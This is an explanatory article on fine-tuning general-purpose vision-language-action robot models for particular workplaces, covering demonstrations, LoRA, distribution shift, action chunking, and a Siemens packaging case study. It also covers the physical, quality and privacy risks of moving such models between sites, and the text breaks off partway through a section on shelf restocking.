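# Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Robot Models for Specific Workplaces, and the Safety Risks of Moving Them Between Environments

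## How a general-purpose robot model works and what fine-tuning changes

A general-purpose robot model, also called a robot foundation model, is a neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks, which engineers then adapt to one robot and one job. With a conventional industrial robot, a technician programs a path for one arm in one work cell, and the arm repeats it until someone changes the program. A general-purpose model instead computes movements from camera images and, usually, a written instruction, so the same network can in principle pack boxes in a factory and fill shelves in a shop. Companies seldom use such a network without further training. They record people operating the robot to perform the target task, then train the network on the recordings. This further training is called fine-tuning, and each recording is called a demonstration.

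*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, defines robotic foundation models by their ability to adapt to varied tasks or robot bodies with little engineering effort. The survey assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of them. A language model made most of the judgements, and experts checked the method.

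The same adaptability creates the safety problem. An engineer can inspect a fixed path and expect the arm to follow it tomorrow, but a fine-tuned network's movements depend on what its cameras pick up. A year of safe work in one building is therefore evidence mainly about that building, and it is much harder to establish how safely the robot will work in the next one.

### From camera images to movement

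Most current general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google coined the term in July 2023 for RT-2, which its researchers built by training a model that already handled text and pictures to produce robot actions as well. In one trial, they placed a can of Coca-Cola near framphotographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although no robot recording had included Swift. The model had learned from internet data to match her name to her face, and from robot data to turn that match into an arm movement.

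π0.7, a recent model from the US company Physical Intelligence, is a network of about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Its inputs are images from several cameras, a short history of earlier images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A vision encoder of 400 million parameters converts the images into lists of numbers, which the vision-language backbone combines with the words. The backbone has 4 billion parameters, including the encoder, and starts out as Google's Gemma 3 model. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert or action head, takes the backbone's internal activity as input and computes commands for the joints or the gripper.

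The action head produces a short sequence of future commands at once, called an action chunk. The robot often carries out only the first part of the chunk before the network processes new images and computes another. The time a chunk covers depends on the control rate, which is the number of commands the robot receives each second. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, could reach 50 commands a second. At that rate, a chunk of 50 commands covers one second, and a robot that executes half of it moves for half a second on one set of images.

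Models predict commands in chunks partly because each prediction takes time to compute. GR00T 2 Turbo, a compact NVIDIA model that runs inside a humanoid robot, takes 124 milliseconds per prediction, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). A robot that needs 50 commands a second uses six in that time, and they have to come from the previous chunk. Running a model on a remote server adds network delay. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions connectivity problems at some of the first sites that used its hosted service.

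Control rate and chunk length differ between robots, so a model meant for many robots must be given both. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) puts them in the text prompt. A template states the robot's name, number of arms, control frequency and number of actions to predict, and the task instruction follows. No other input describes the robot's control conventions to the network. Anyone moving such a model to a new robot must therefore get this text right, because the model's outputs make sense only for the robot described in the prompt.

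### The current models

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released OpenVLA in June 2024. It is now an older model, but it matters because anyone could download and retrain it. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Like RT-2, it outputs movements as tokens, the units language models use for text. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and chose one, which loses some precision. Most newer models compute continuous values instead.

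Physical Intelligence followed π0 with π0.5, π0.6 and, in April 2026, π0.7, the newest version it lists by name. In October 2026 the company began offering its "latest models" for fine-tuning through an online interface, without giving their version numbers.

NVIDIA's family of robot models is called GR00T. Version 1.7 is an open VLA with 3 billion parameters. Its successor, GR00T 2, appeared on November 9, 2026, and NVIDIA calls it a "world action model" (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL*, 2026). According to Infobae, GR00T 2 predicts a video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would produce it. NVIDIA plans to release the weights in December 2026.

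*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest model, released a day after GR00T 2, as the company's most capable VLA. The model replaces Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* says can control anything from tabletop arms to full humanoids. Version 2.5 combines two models. One analyses instructions and video and makes a plan, and the other generates the movement commands. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* adds that the system runs on cloud servers and that only Google's partners have access so far.

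Who holds the weights affects what a workplace can check. Customers of a hosted model send in sensor data and get back a list of actions, and they have no access to the weights behind it, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* points out. Physical Intelligence also expects to update the models behind its service rapidly. A customer who fine-tunes again on an updated model gets a new policy, even with the same demonstrations, and the test results for the old one do not automatically apply. (A policy is the trained rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next.)

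### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy assigns a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. In symbols, and slightly simplified from the form that Ai and colleagues give, training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) ]

Here oₜ stands for the sensor readings at time t, ℓ for the instruction, and Aₜ for the chunk of actions the demonstrator took starting at time t. The policy with weights θ is π_θ, and E is the average over all moments in the training data.

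This formula contains no term for collisions, broken goods or frightened bystanders, so if a demonstrator swung the arm close to a colleague, the policy is trained to copy that swing like any other movement. The loss is also averaged only over recorded moments, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in situations that nobody recorded. Developers have somewhat reduced their dependence on good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed attempts and on the robot's own earlier runs, with labels for speed, mistakes and quality (scored from 1 to 5), so that an operator can later request fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Others follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task.

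Flow matching is the usual method for producing continuous actions. During training, a program takes a demonstrated chunk Y₀, draws a chunk of random noise Y₁, and blends them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1: Y_τ = (1 − τ)Y₀ + τY₁. The action head receives the blend and learns to predict Y₁ − Y₀, the direction from the demonstration to the noise. For example, if the demonstrated movement is 4 centimetres, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.5, the blend is 1.5 and the correct prediction is −5. Subtracting half of −5 from 1.5 recovers the 4. In use there is no demonstration, so the action head starts with pure noise at τ = 1 and follows its own predictions back to τ = 0, which takes the Qwen Team only a few steps.

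Flow matching helps when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose half the demonstrators went left around an obstacle and half went right. A network that learned the average movement would steer the arm into the obstacle, whereas in flow matching the random starting point determines which side the arm takes. Identical images can therefore lead to different movements on different attempts, so one successful attempt, or rollout, is weak evidence of reliability.

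### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning usually keeps the same loss and changes the data. Training continues from the general model's weights on demonstrations from the target job, with far fewer examples than in pretraining. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T N1.6, a 2025 version, for 300,000 steps with 16,384 examples per step, or about 4.9 billion examples. Fine-tuning on a task typically took 10,000 to 30,000 steps with at most about a thousand examples per step. That is up to about 30 million examples, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

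GR00T 2 needs even less data for fine-tuning. In NVIDIA's test on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, average success was 40% without any demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. According to Infobae, the five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single gaming graphics card. However, NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% average is a poor guide to how well the model would do on a task that a factory happens to need.

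Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Most of the weights are in matrices, and a typical matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. The computer also has to store a correction and usually some running averages for each weight, so memory runs out quickly.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced for language models in 2021, greatly reduces how many numbers training has to adjust. It keeps the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, each contains 131,072 numbers. Training then adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W, or about 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. An engineer can store one pair of thin matrices for each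 workplace and remove a pair to get the general model back.

The 1.6% does not measure how much the behaviour changes. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can shift every entry in it. Its rank is at most 32, which restricts the pattern of the change, but a low-rank change can still redirect an arm.

Developers can also freeze parts of the network. In NVIDIA's guide to GR00T 1.7, the language model stays fixed while the rest trains on 400 demonstrations of a simulated humanoid moving an apple onto a plate. Any of these methods can cause the model to lose some of its earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. According to UA.News, Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, describes the tradeoff as one between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many things.

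In practice, fine-tuning happens in rounds. Customers of Physical Intelligence collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose which demonstrations to collect next. Almond, a small robot maker, repeated this process for four days before its robot could remove the rough edges from small parts called spacers. The method is sensible, but it relies on the failures that happened to occur during testing at one site.

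### Domains and distribution shift

A domain is the setting a robot works in: its objects, layout, lighting, people, instructions and rules. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The training examples follow one probability distribution over sensor readings, instructions and correct actions, and the workplace follows another. The sensor readings may differ while the correct response to each stays the same, as when the same box arrives under dimmer lamps. The correct response may also differ between scenes that look alike. For example, a pallet in front of a door may be normal at one site but block a fire exit at another, and the robot cannot tell which from sharper images alone.

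It helps to keep the sources of shift apart, because each calls for a different test.

- Objects: a new package may be shinier, softer or heavier than those in the demonstrations. Weight is awkward, since a camera does not register it before the grasp.
- Layout and surroundings: shelf height, background, lighting and camera position can all change while the task stays the same.
- People: staff who know the robot keep their distance, whereas customers and children may not. Demonstrations recorded in a closed cell contain no bystanders at all.
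- Instructions: a different wording, language or house term for the same job.
- Embodiment: the physical robot, with its arms, grippers, cameras and joints.

A robot's embodiment can change without any visible change in its hardware. The demonstrations in NVIDIA's guide pass through a controller, a program that keeps the humanoid balanced and turns the operator's hand movements into joint targets. The model learns to imitate these targets. The guide warns that a different controller produces different training data for the same motion, so a site that replaces the controller has changed the domain.

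Published tests cover these sources unevenly. The Qwen Team varied object layout, lighting, background, instructions, sensor noise and the robot. Qwen-VLA succeeded in 97.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and in 76.9% on average in trials with real two-armed robots under unfamiliar conditions. Its success rate was 26.6% on DOMINO, a test of dynamic manipulation for which it had no specific training. The tasks differ in difficulty, so not all of the drop comes from the change in conditions. The team's list of variations doesn't include people walking into the scene, the variation that matters most for injury.

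### Why small errors grow

A robot's actions change the scene and therefore its next sensor readings. Kube and colleagues stress this difference from a program that sorts photographs, which can misjudge one picture without affecting the next. For example, a gripper might close two millimetres too far to the left and tilt a box, which then appears tilted in the next image. If the demonstrators always grasped cleanly, no recording contains a tilted box, so the policy's next movement is likely to be worse than the first and to take the scene even further from anything in the data.

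Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic mathematical bound on this effect in 2010. In a task of T steps, each step receives a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average probability per step that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured in situations the demonstrator encounters. The policy's expected total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

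For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, out of a worst possible total of 100. A policy can reach this bound. Over 100 steps, the error probabilities add up to 0.1. If all of that falls on the first step, one attempt in ten goes wrong immediately. If the policy never recovers, each of those attempts gets the worst total of 100, so the average over all attempts is 10. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the task and the policy still never recovers, the average is about 5.

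A learner does much better when it trains on states it reaches itself. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed running the current policy, having a person supply the correct action for the situations it got into, and adding those examples to the training data for the next round. The extra loss is then of order εT, which is 0.1 for the same numbers. The gain depends on mistakes being easy to repair. A crooked grasp may take one extra step to fix, but a dropped glass vial ruins the whole attempt however good the later data are. For such errors, the bound rises back towards εT².

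Both results are upper limits, and actual policies often do better because broad pretraining data include some recoveries. The mathematics also treats an action as either matching the demonstrator's or not, so applying it to continuous joint commands requires choosing a tolerance. The most important assumption here is that training and use take place in the same environment, so a value of ε measured in one factory applies only to that factory. If a move to another site raises ε from 0.001 to 0.005, the bound for a 100-step task rises from 10 to 50, and the new value can't be determined from the old site's records.

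Action chunks change the calculation by reducing the number of decisions. A robot that executes ten actions from each chunk makes 10 decisions in 100 steps. If the chance of a bad decision stayed at 0.001, the worst case would fall from 10 to 1. But ten correct actions in a row are harder to predict than one, and if the error rate per chunk is ten times as high, the advantage disappears. Chunks also have a drawback that the bound does not include, which is that new images do not affect the robot's movement while it executes a chunk. At 50 commands a second, executing 25 actions takes half a second, and a hand that enters the robot's path during that time does not change the commands. Protection during that half second has to come from a safety function, which is a separately engineered stop or speed limit that does not depend on the policy.

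### The harms at stake

A success rate measures how often a robot reaches its goal, but not what happens when it fails or what harm it does along the way. UA.News reports that robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success. In the other 4% of attempts, the robots could have set the parts down again or crushed them.

Injury depends much more on force, speed and how close people are than on whether the task succeeds, since a robot can finish its job and still strike someone. The machine matters as much as the model. Physical Intelligence works with Almond's bench robot, but also with a company whose wheel loader fills dump trucks with no operator on board. A command error that scratches a spacer on the bench robot could kill a person if the wheel loader made an error of the same relative size.

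Damaged goods are the easiest harm to notice because a torn carton or a broken bottle is usually counted as a failure, while a quality fault may not be. According to Infobae, NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that GR00T 2 sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a half-tightened screw. A robot that misses such an error records the task as complete. The fault is discovered later, perhaps by a customer, and by then thousands of products may have it. In a medicine or a brake, a quality fault can injure someone who was never near the robot.

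A robot on a security patrol can cause harm by misjudging people, either flagging an employee as an intruder or passing by someone who has collapsed. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm catches more emergencies but also accuses more innocent people. Moving the robot to a new site can make either error more common, because the same behavior can mean different things in different places. Someone lying on the floor at night may have collapsed if they are in an office, but may only be asleep if they are in a railway station.

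Unlike the other risks, loss of privacy doesn't require a malfunction. A robot with cameras records whoever is present, including people who never agreed to work with it. Fine-tuning gives the company a reason to keep the recordings, and if the model is hosted elsewhere, the robot routinely sends images off the premises. The training data raise the same issue on a larger scale. For GR00T 2, NVIDIA used 402,730 hours of video from people who wore head cameras while they worked, and it has published 100,000 hours of that footage.

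## Fine-tuning a robot model for one packaging job at a Siemens factory

In 2026, Siemens engineers fine-tuned π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, for a single packaging step at their plant in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that after two weeks on the factory floor and about 10 hours of demonstrations recorded there, the success rates "did not meet expectations". The paper is most useful for its record of how the robot failed.

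### The task and the robot cell

Each cardboard package already contains the main product when it reaches the robot. The robot has to take one transparent plastic bag from a pile of similar bags and fit it into the remaining space. The bag holds a user manual and a connector cable. The package must close flat, so neither the bag nor anything in it may stick up above the product. A robot can pick up a single bag, put it in the right package and still fail because the cable's plug is lying on top of the product.

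Transparent bags in a pile are hard to tell apart because their edges overlap and the camera sees through them. Their contents also slide around, so the safe place to grip changes each time.

The cell had two UR7e arms with two-finger grippers, and the engineers added 3D-printed fingertips for handling plastic. Each wrist had a camera, and a third was mounted on the cell. The engineers also installed light panels, and fixtures that held the box and the bin in place. These removed much of the variation in lighting and layout that the policy would otherwise have had to handle. That is sensible in a factory, but it means the results apply to a cell with the same light panels and fixtures.

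Operators recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset, whose tracking system set the positions of the grippers. The control software turned the operators' movements into the 500 commands a second that the arms require, let the arms give way slightly on contact, and planned motions to avoid collisions. The team worked hard to make this control responsive, because operators who get feedback late tend to overcorrect, and the policy then learns to imitate the overcorrections.

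Before going to the factory, the team practised in a copy of the cell in a Siemens laboratory, where they had to give up two techniques that human packers use. Packers shake the bag to settle its contents at the bottom, but shaking is fast and hard to perform consistently by remote control. π0.5 also has no memory, and images from halfway through a shake look much like those from the start, so the model cannot tell how much shaking it has done. The second technique, curling the bag to fit the space, took more dexterity than the operators could reliably manage through the robot.

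In the sequence that replaced these motions, one arm grips an empty part of the bag, lifts it so that gravity pulls the contents down, and inserts the bag. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat. The team collected around 900 demonstrations while developing this sequence. Once operators had a sequence they could repeat, they recorded demonstrations faster and made far fewer errors.

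### Collecting demonstrations in rounds

On site, the Siemens team began with an easier version of the job and made it harder in steps. In that version, the contents of each bag lay at one end, the robot could grasp the bags without moving them first, and the bin held fewer bags than usual.

The first round, with all three simplifications, produced 693 demonstrations. For the second, the team recorded 199 demonstrations in which the robot might have to shift a bag away from the bin wall before grasping it. The third round had no simplifications and produced 1,401 demonstrations with dense piles and scrambled bags, as in production. Between rounds, the operators recorded 242 recoveries from mistakes. In total, the team recorded 2,535 demonstrations on site, averaging about 14 seconds each.

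After each round, people reviewed every recording and removed the faulty ones, which made up less than 5% of the data. The engineers then fine-tuned the original π0.5 weights on everything collected so far, instead of continuing from the previous round's policy. In the first two rounds they used LoRA, with 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, because it fitted on the one graphics card in the cell's computer. After the third round they switched to full fine-tuning on a Siemens computing cluster, with 60,000 steps of 128 examples. Counting repeats, the final policy trained on eight times as many examples as each earlier policy. Its data and training method also differed, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

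The policy had to succeed in at least 70% of test attempts before the team moved on to the next round. This is a good way to use two weeks, since failures are easier to diagnose in a simple scene. But the team applied this threshold before the final increase in difficulty, and a policy that passes with tidy bags may still fail with scrambled ones, even in the same cell with the same robot and lamps.

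### Recovery demonstrations

A recovery demonstration starts from a mistake and shows how to correct it, so the policy has an example to imitate when its own grasp goes wrong. The 242 recovery demonstrations, just under a tenth of the on-site data, covered failed grasps, picking up several bags at once, and imperfect placement.

The operators had to stage these mistakes by steering the robot into a failed state. The team names this as a weakness because staged failures may differ from those the policy produces. For example, an operator might stage a bad grasp by holding the bag by a corner, while the policy's usual bad grasp pinches the cable through the plastic. The team recommends letting the policy run in future work and having a person take over when it goes wrong. The recordings would then begin in states that the policy reaches itself, which is what made the 2011 method of Ross, Gordon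 and Bagnell effective.

*CARE* (2026) creates artificial failures that follow the pattern of the policy's own errors. It first runs the policy and collects failures from 100 attempts in simulation and on real robots. For each stage of the task, it models how the robot tends to deviate, then creates new failure states with similar deviations. On real robots, people demonstrate the corrections from these states.

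Where a recovery recording begins also matters. If it includes the mistake, imitation trains the policy to make the mistake as well as to correct it. More subtly, the policy may learn to treat the preceding mistake as its cue for the correction, as *RePO-VLA* (2026) points out. The remedy is to cut off everything before the recovery starts and store the rest as a separate episode. Where the recovery ends matters too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026), the existing policy takes over at the end of a correction to test whether it can continue from there.

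The team did not vary the share of recoveries in the Siemens data, so the best share is unknown. *RaC* (2025) argues for deliberately collecting many recoveries, as a skill of their own, alongside full demonstrations.

### Moving while the model computes

The simplest option is to stop the arm while the model computes each action chunk, but the pauses slow the work and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations, which have no pauses. With asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The Siemens team used a form of this called real-time chunking and found it critical for smooth and accurate movement.

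The new chunk may follow a different plan from the old one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that would take the arm over an obstacle and a new one that would take it underneath. Switching between them halfway causes a violent jerk. Averaging them reduces the jerk but can steer the arm towards the obstacle.

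Real-time chunking makes the new chunk agree with the old one where they overlap. The delay d is the number of commands the robot executes while the model computes. On the robot that Black and colleagues used, which received 50 commands a second, computing and network delay took up about six commands. By the time the new chunk arrives, the moment for its first d commands has passed, so the algorithm sets them to what the robot will have done anyway. It then generates the rest to fit, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. This works with flow-matching models without retraining. At each step from noise to movement, the algorithm pulls the new chunk towards the old one, with a weight Wᵢ for command i:

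Wᵢ = 1 for i < d

Wᵢ = cᵢ (e^cᵢ − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

Wᵢ = 0 for i ≥ H − s

H is the length of a chunk, and s is the number of commands the robot executes before the next computation starts. With H = 16, d = 4 and s = 5, the first four commands have a weight of 1, so they stay fixed. The weight falls from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven, so new images can change each command more than the one before it. The last five have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the model generates them freely.

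Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on two-armed robots in six tasks, including striking a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 attempts across all methods and delays, which took 28 hours of robot time. An extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds did not slow the work with real-time chunking, but the stop-and-wait method got steadily slower. With methods that average overlapping chunks, the extra delay made the arms shake so hard that they triggered the robot's protective stop. The weights were the same in each case, so a change in network delay or execution software can make a working policy unusable.

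Real-time chunking becomes less reliable at long delays, according to Agouzoul (2026) in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*. In a simulated test with a smaller model, its success rate fell from about 75% without delay to about 20% at a delay of 20 commands. Another method, which uses a small extra network to correct every command based on the latest image, still succeeded about 58% of the time at that delay. Agouzoul estimates that π0 would have a delay of one command on a consumer graphics card beside the robot, and 13 on a slow cloud server over a 4G connection. Siemens ran its policy on a computer in the cell, so a factory that moved the same policy to a remote server would have to test it again.

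A robot that moves smoothly may still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) criticises existing real-time methods for concentrating on the transitions between chunks and often overlooking how soon the robot responds to a change. With real-time chunking, the robot carries out the fixed commands whatever the newest image shows. *RAVEL* (2026), a more recent method, tries to shorten the wait by having the model keep refining pending commands as new visual information arrives.

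### How the robot failed

For the final evaluation, the Siemens team ran three trials, each with a pile of 30 randomly placed bags. The policy had one minute per bag. In the first trial the contents of the bags lay at one end, and in the other two there were no simplifications. The team noted every error in the failed attempts of those two harder trials. Some attempts contained more than one error, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

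- Contents left on top of the product: 65% of failed attempts
- More than one bag grasped: 23%
- Bag not fully inserted: 15%
- Poor or failed grasp: 15%

The paper does not state how many attempts failed, but the percentages narrow it down. In the third trial, two categories each account for 7.7% of failures, which is one in 13, and 23% is three in 13. Thirteen failures in each trial would fit all the published figures and put success at 17 out of 30, or about 57%. Twenty-six failures per trial would fit just as well and put success at only 13%. The higher figure seems more likely because the policy's predecessors had to pass a 70% threshold. Even if the observed rate was 57%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 68%, because there were only 60 attempts.

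Most of the problems came after the robot had grasped an object. This agrees with *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), which found that such models could pick up randomly placed objects within a single task but still struggled to place them precisely. The most common failure at Siemens was the one that shaking is meant to prevent, so leaving out that motion may well have reduced performance considerably, though nobody can say how much without a comparison. The team also attributes failures to small accessories being hidden under the manual and to the hook on a network cable, which caught on the manual when the arm tried to push the cable down.

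The team thinks poor camera views caused a large proportion of the failures. During insertion, the wrist camera captures the space in the box from an extreme angle, with much of the view blocked. More demonstrations can't supply information missing from the images, so the team suggests adding a view from the second arm's wrist camera. This problem comes from the cell's camera setup, so a different arrangement might remove it or create a new one. The lack of memory is a limitation of the model itself and would remain in any workplace.

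### Faults that would leave the cell

Requiring the box to close flat can reveal some packing faults. For example, a plug on top of the product can hold the lid up, and the next machine or worker may notice. But a box with no bag still closes flat, as does a box with two bags if both fit. In one failed attempt shown in the paper, the robot picked up several bags and dropped one outside the box. If a box went on without a bag, the customer would receive a product with no cable or manual, which could be dangerous if the manual contained safety instructions.

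Damage to the product could also go unnoticed. The second arm presses the bag onto the product, and a bent connector looks much like an intact one once the bag is closed. None of the four failure categories covers damaged contents.

Such a fault could reach the customer if nobody checks the box after packing. Siemens' *Automated pick-and-pack line with AI* describes a line at the Erlangen plant where robots put product boxes into shipping cartons with almost no manual work. On a line like that, the customer may be the first person to open the box. Weighing each box could reveal a missing or extra bag, but not a bent connector. The trials did not test what happens after packing. People judged each attempt, and the bag was then removed whether or not the attempt had succeeded.

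### What factories require

Kube and colleagues reviewed 125 publications on industrial robotics to establish what factories need from robots. They derived eleven requirements: adaptability, safety and legal compliance, cooperation with people, reliability, precision, real-time performance, affordable integration, explainability, perception with several kinds of sensor, standardised testing, and modest data needs.

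The best of the 324 models in the survey, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. About three quarters of the models met at least one criterion for adaptability, but only 17% did so for precision, 7% for integration, 5% for real-time performance, and 3% (11 models) for safety and compliance. Researchers have thus concentrated on making models that can do many things, while the Siemens job required one task done precisely and at a steady pace.

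These scores measure what developers documented in their papers, and they are probably too low. The language model that graded them was instructed to reject any criterion without clear evidence. On three models that an expert also graded, it missed 23% of the criteria that the expert considered fulfilled. Every criterion also counts equally toward the total, so a missing safety feature lowers the score no more than a missing piece of documentation.

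The survey also discusses energy use, which success rates don't measure. The graphics card in the Siemens cell, an RTX 5090, can use more than twice as much power as a typical collaborative robot arm. Smaller computers would use less energy but take longer to compute each chunk.

### Retraining for a whole industry

Siemens collected about 10 hours of on-site data for one packaging step, and a different job would need new demonstrations. Lejoin Intelligence's *KUAVO-VLA-1.0* proposes sharing part of that work across many jobs through a "domain-specialized foundation model", which serves one type of robot in one kind of setting but still covers many tasks. Engineers then fine-tune it for each job. It sits between a general model, which covers many robots, settings and tasks that a given factory will mostly never use, and a model fine-tuned for a single task, which leaves the company to repeat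 the work for the next one. Similar specialized language models already exist for law, medicine and finance. Robotics has lagged behind, according to the paper, because people have to record the data with a physical robot, whereas text is available to copy.

The company started from LingBot-VLA-2.0, a general model with 6 billion parameters. It retrained the model on 680 hours of demonstrations covering 100 industrial tasks on its Kuavo humanoid robot, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 25 test tasks. Reviewers rejected any recording in which an arm hit the workpiece, a fixture or the robot itself. The remaining recordings all show successful attempts, whereas Siemens devoted about a tenth of its on-site data to recoveries.

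In the comparison, each model made 20 passes over the same demonstrations for a task and then attempted the task 15 times. Twenty of the tasks were among the 100 used for retraining, and five were not. The progress score gives partial credit for completed steps.

| Model | Success, 20 industrial tasks | Success, 5 held-out tasks | Progress, all 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
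| π0.5 | 12.3% | 14.7% | 32.1% |
| LingBot-VLA-2.0 | 14.0% | 25.3% | 42.1% |
| KUAVO-VLA-1.0 | 49.7% | 42.7% | 74.5% |

The comparison with LingBot-VLA-2.0 is the most informative because the two networks have the same design and initial training. KUAVO-VLA-1.0 made more progress on all 25 tasks. Its success rate was higher on 17 tasks and tied on five. This overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The retraining clearly helped on this robot, but the reason is less clear.

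One reason for KUAVO-VLA-1.0's lead on the 20 industrial tasks is repetition. Its retraining data already included the demonstrations used for the final fine-tuning, so it was trained on them 30 times and the other models 20 times. The five held-out tasks remove this advantage. KUAVO-VLA-1.0 again made more progress on every one of them, but its success rate was higher on two, lower on two, and tied on one (p = 0.63). Sorting snacks accounts for most of the gap in the average.

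Lejoin Intelligence concludes that five tasks are too few to show whether the success rate really improved. The project's website, Leju Robotics' *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, however, presents the same difference in success rate as a sign of transferable skill rather than memorised tasks. It also claims that new jobs will typically need far fewer demonstrations, but the benchmark did not test this because every model received the same number.

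Another difficulty is that the retraining taught the model about the Kuavo's body and industrial work at the same time. Apart from the test tasks, KUAVO-VLA-1.0 had 544 hours of additional practice on this robot. Much of the gain could come from learning how the robot's arms move, which would weaken the case for an industry-wide model. Retraining the same base model on 680 hours of household tasks with the same robot would help separate the two explanations, but the company did not include this control.

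The company also chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and ran its competitors' models. This is a conflict of interest, as it is when the robot maker AGIBOT publishes factory results about its own machines. The competing models used their developers' default training settings, and according to the report, some may have been poorly tuned rather than incapable. π0.5, for instance, failed every attempt at both packaging tasks, but it packed at least some of the bags at Siemens, where engineers adjusted the data round by round. GR00T N1.7 is also only half the size of KUAVO-VLA-1.0. In the company's favour, it tested the final version of each model instead of picking its best version, and it is releasing the data and weights so others can repeat the work.

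More industrial data evidently did not solve the problems of memory and precision, and some of the failures resemble those in Erlangen. One held-out task was to squeeze a toy four times and put it down. KUAVO-VLA-1.0 completed 66% of the steps on average but never the whole task, because successive squeezes look alike and the images don't show how many it has done. In an assembly task, it failed all 15 attempts to fit a cylinder into a ring, because it brought the two close together but could not align them precisely enough. Its average success rate on the two packaging tasks was 37%.

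The robot's control loop is a more direct safety concern. It runs at 10 commands a second and executes each chunk of 50 in full, so the robot moves for five seconds before the model processes new images. A person can walk several metres in that time. The testers ended an attempt if there was a collision, but the success and progress scores don't distinguish collisions from harmless failures.

The report also gives a reason for testing on the real robot each time. In earlier training runs, the version of the model that best predicted the recorded movements was repeatedly not the one that worked best on the robot. This matters for the Kuavo 5 and 5W, two other versions of the humanoid. The model can run on them unchanged because they accept the same commands as the Kuavo4pro, but all the training data and test results come from the Kuavo4pro.

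## Training robots to restock shop shelves

At Siemens, operators had to stage mistakes to record how the robot should correct them. Two studies of shop restocking instead trained policies on the robots' own attempts, including the failures. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) used one humanoid and 81 demonstrations. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots with a shared policy that kept changing while they worked.

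Neither team reports trials among customers. Sala Sisó and colleagues are preparing for an operating supermarket but tested their robot in a replica with a real shelf, trolley and product box. Wang and colleagues varied the products, clutter and shelf layouts to resemble those in shops.

### Bags of chips in a replica store

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, had to take a bag of chips from an open box on the trolley, turn its torso towards the shelf, put the bag down and turn back for the next one. Its policy started from a public version of GR00T N1.6 that could already move an apple onto a plate with the same type of robot.

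The 81 demonstrations lasted 51.5 minutes in total. They all used one kind of chips, with the bags spread evenly over the positions in the box. Some demonstrations covered a single bag and others a whole box of six, and the team kept each sequence as one recording. Cutting such a sequence into one clip per bag is more common, but it teaches the policy to stand still just when it should reach for the next bag. This happens because too few commands remain near the end of a clip to fill an action chunk, so GR00T's training software repeats the last one. A whole-box recording includes the movement from one bag to the next, so the policy can learn to continue.

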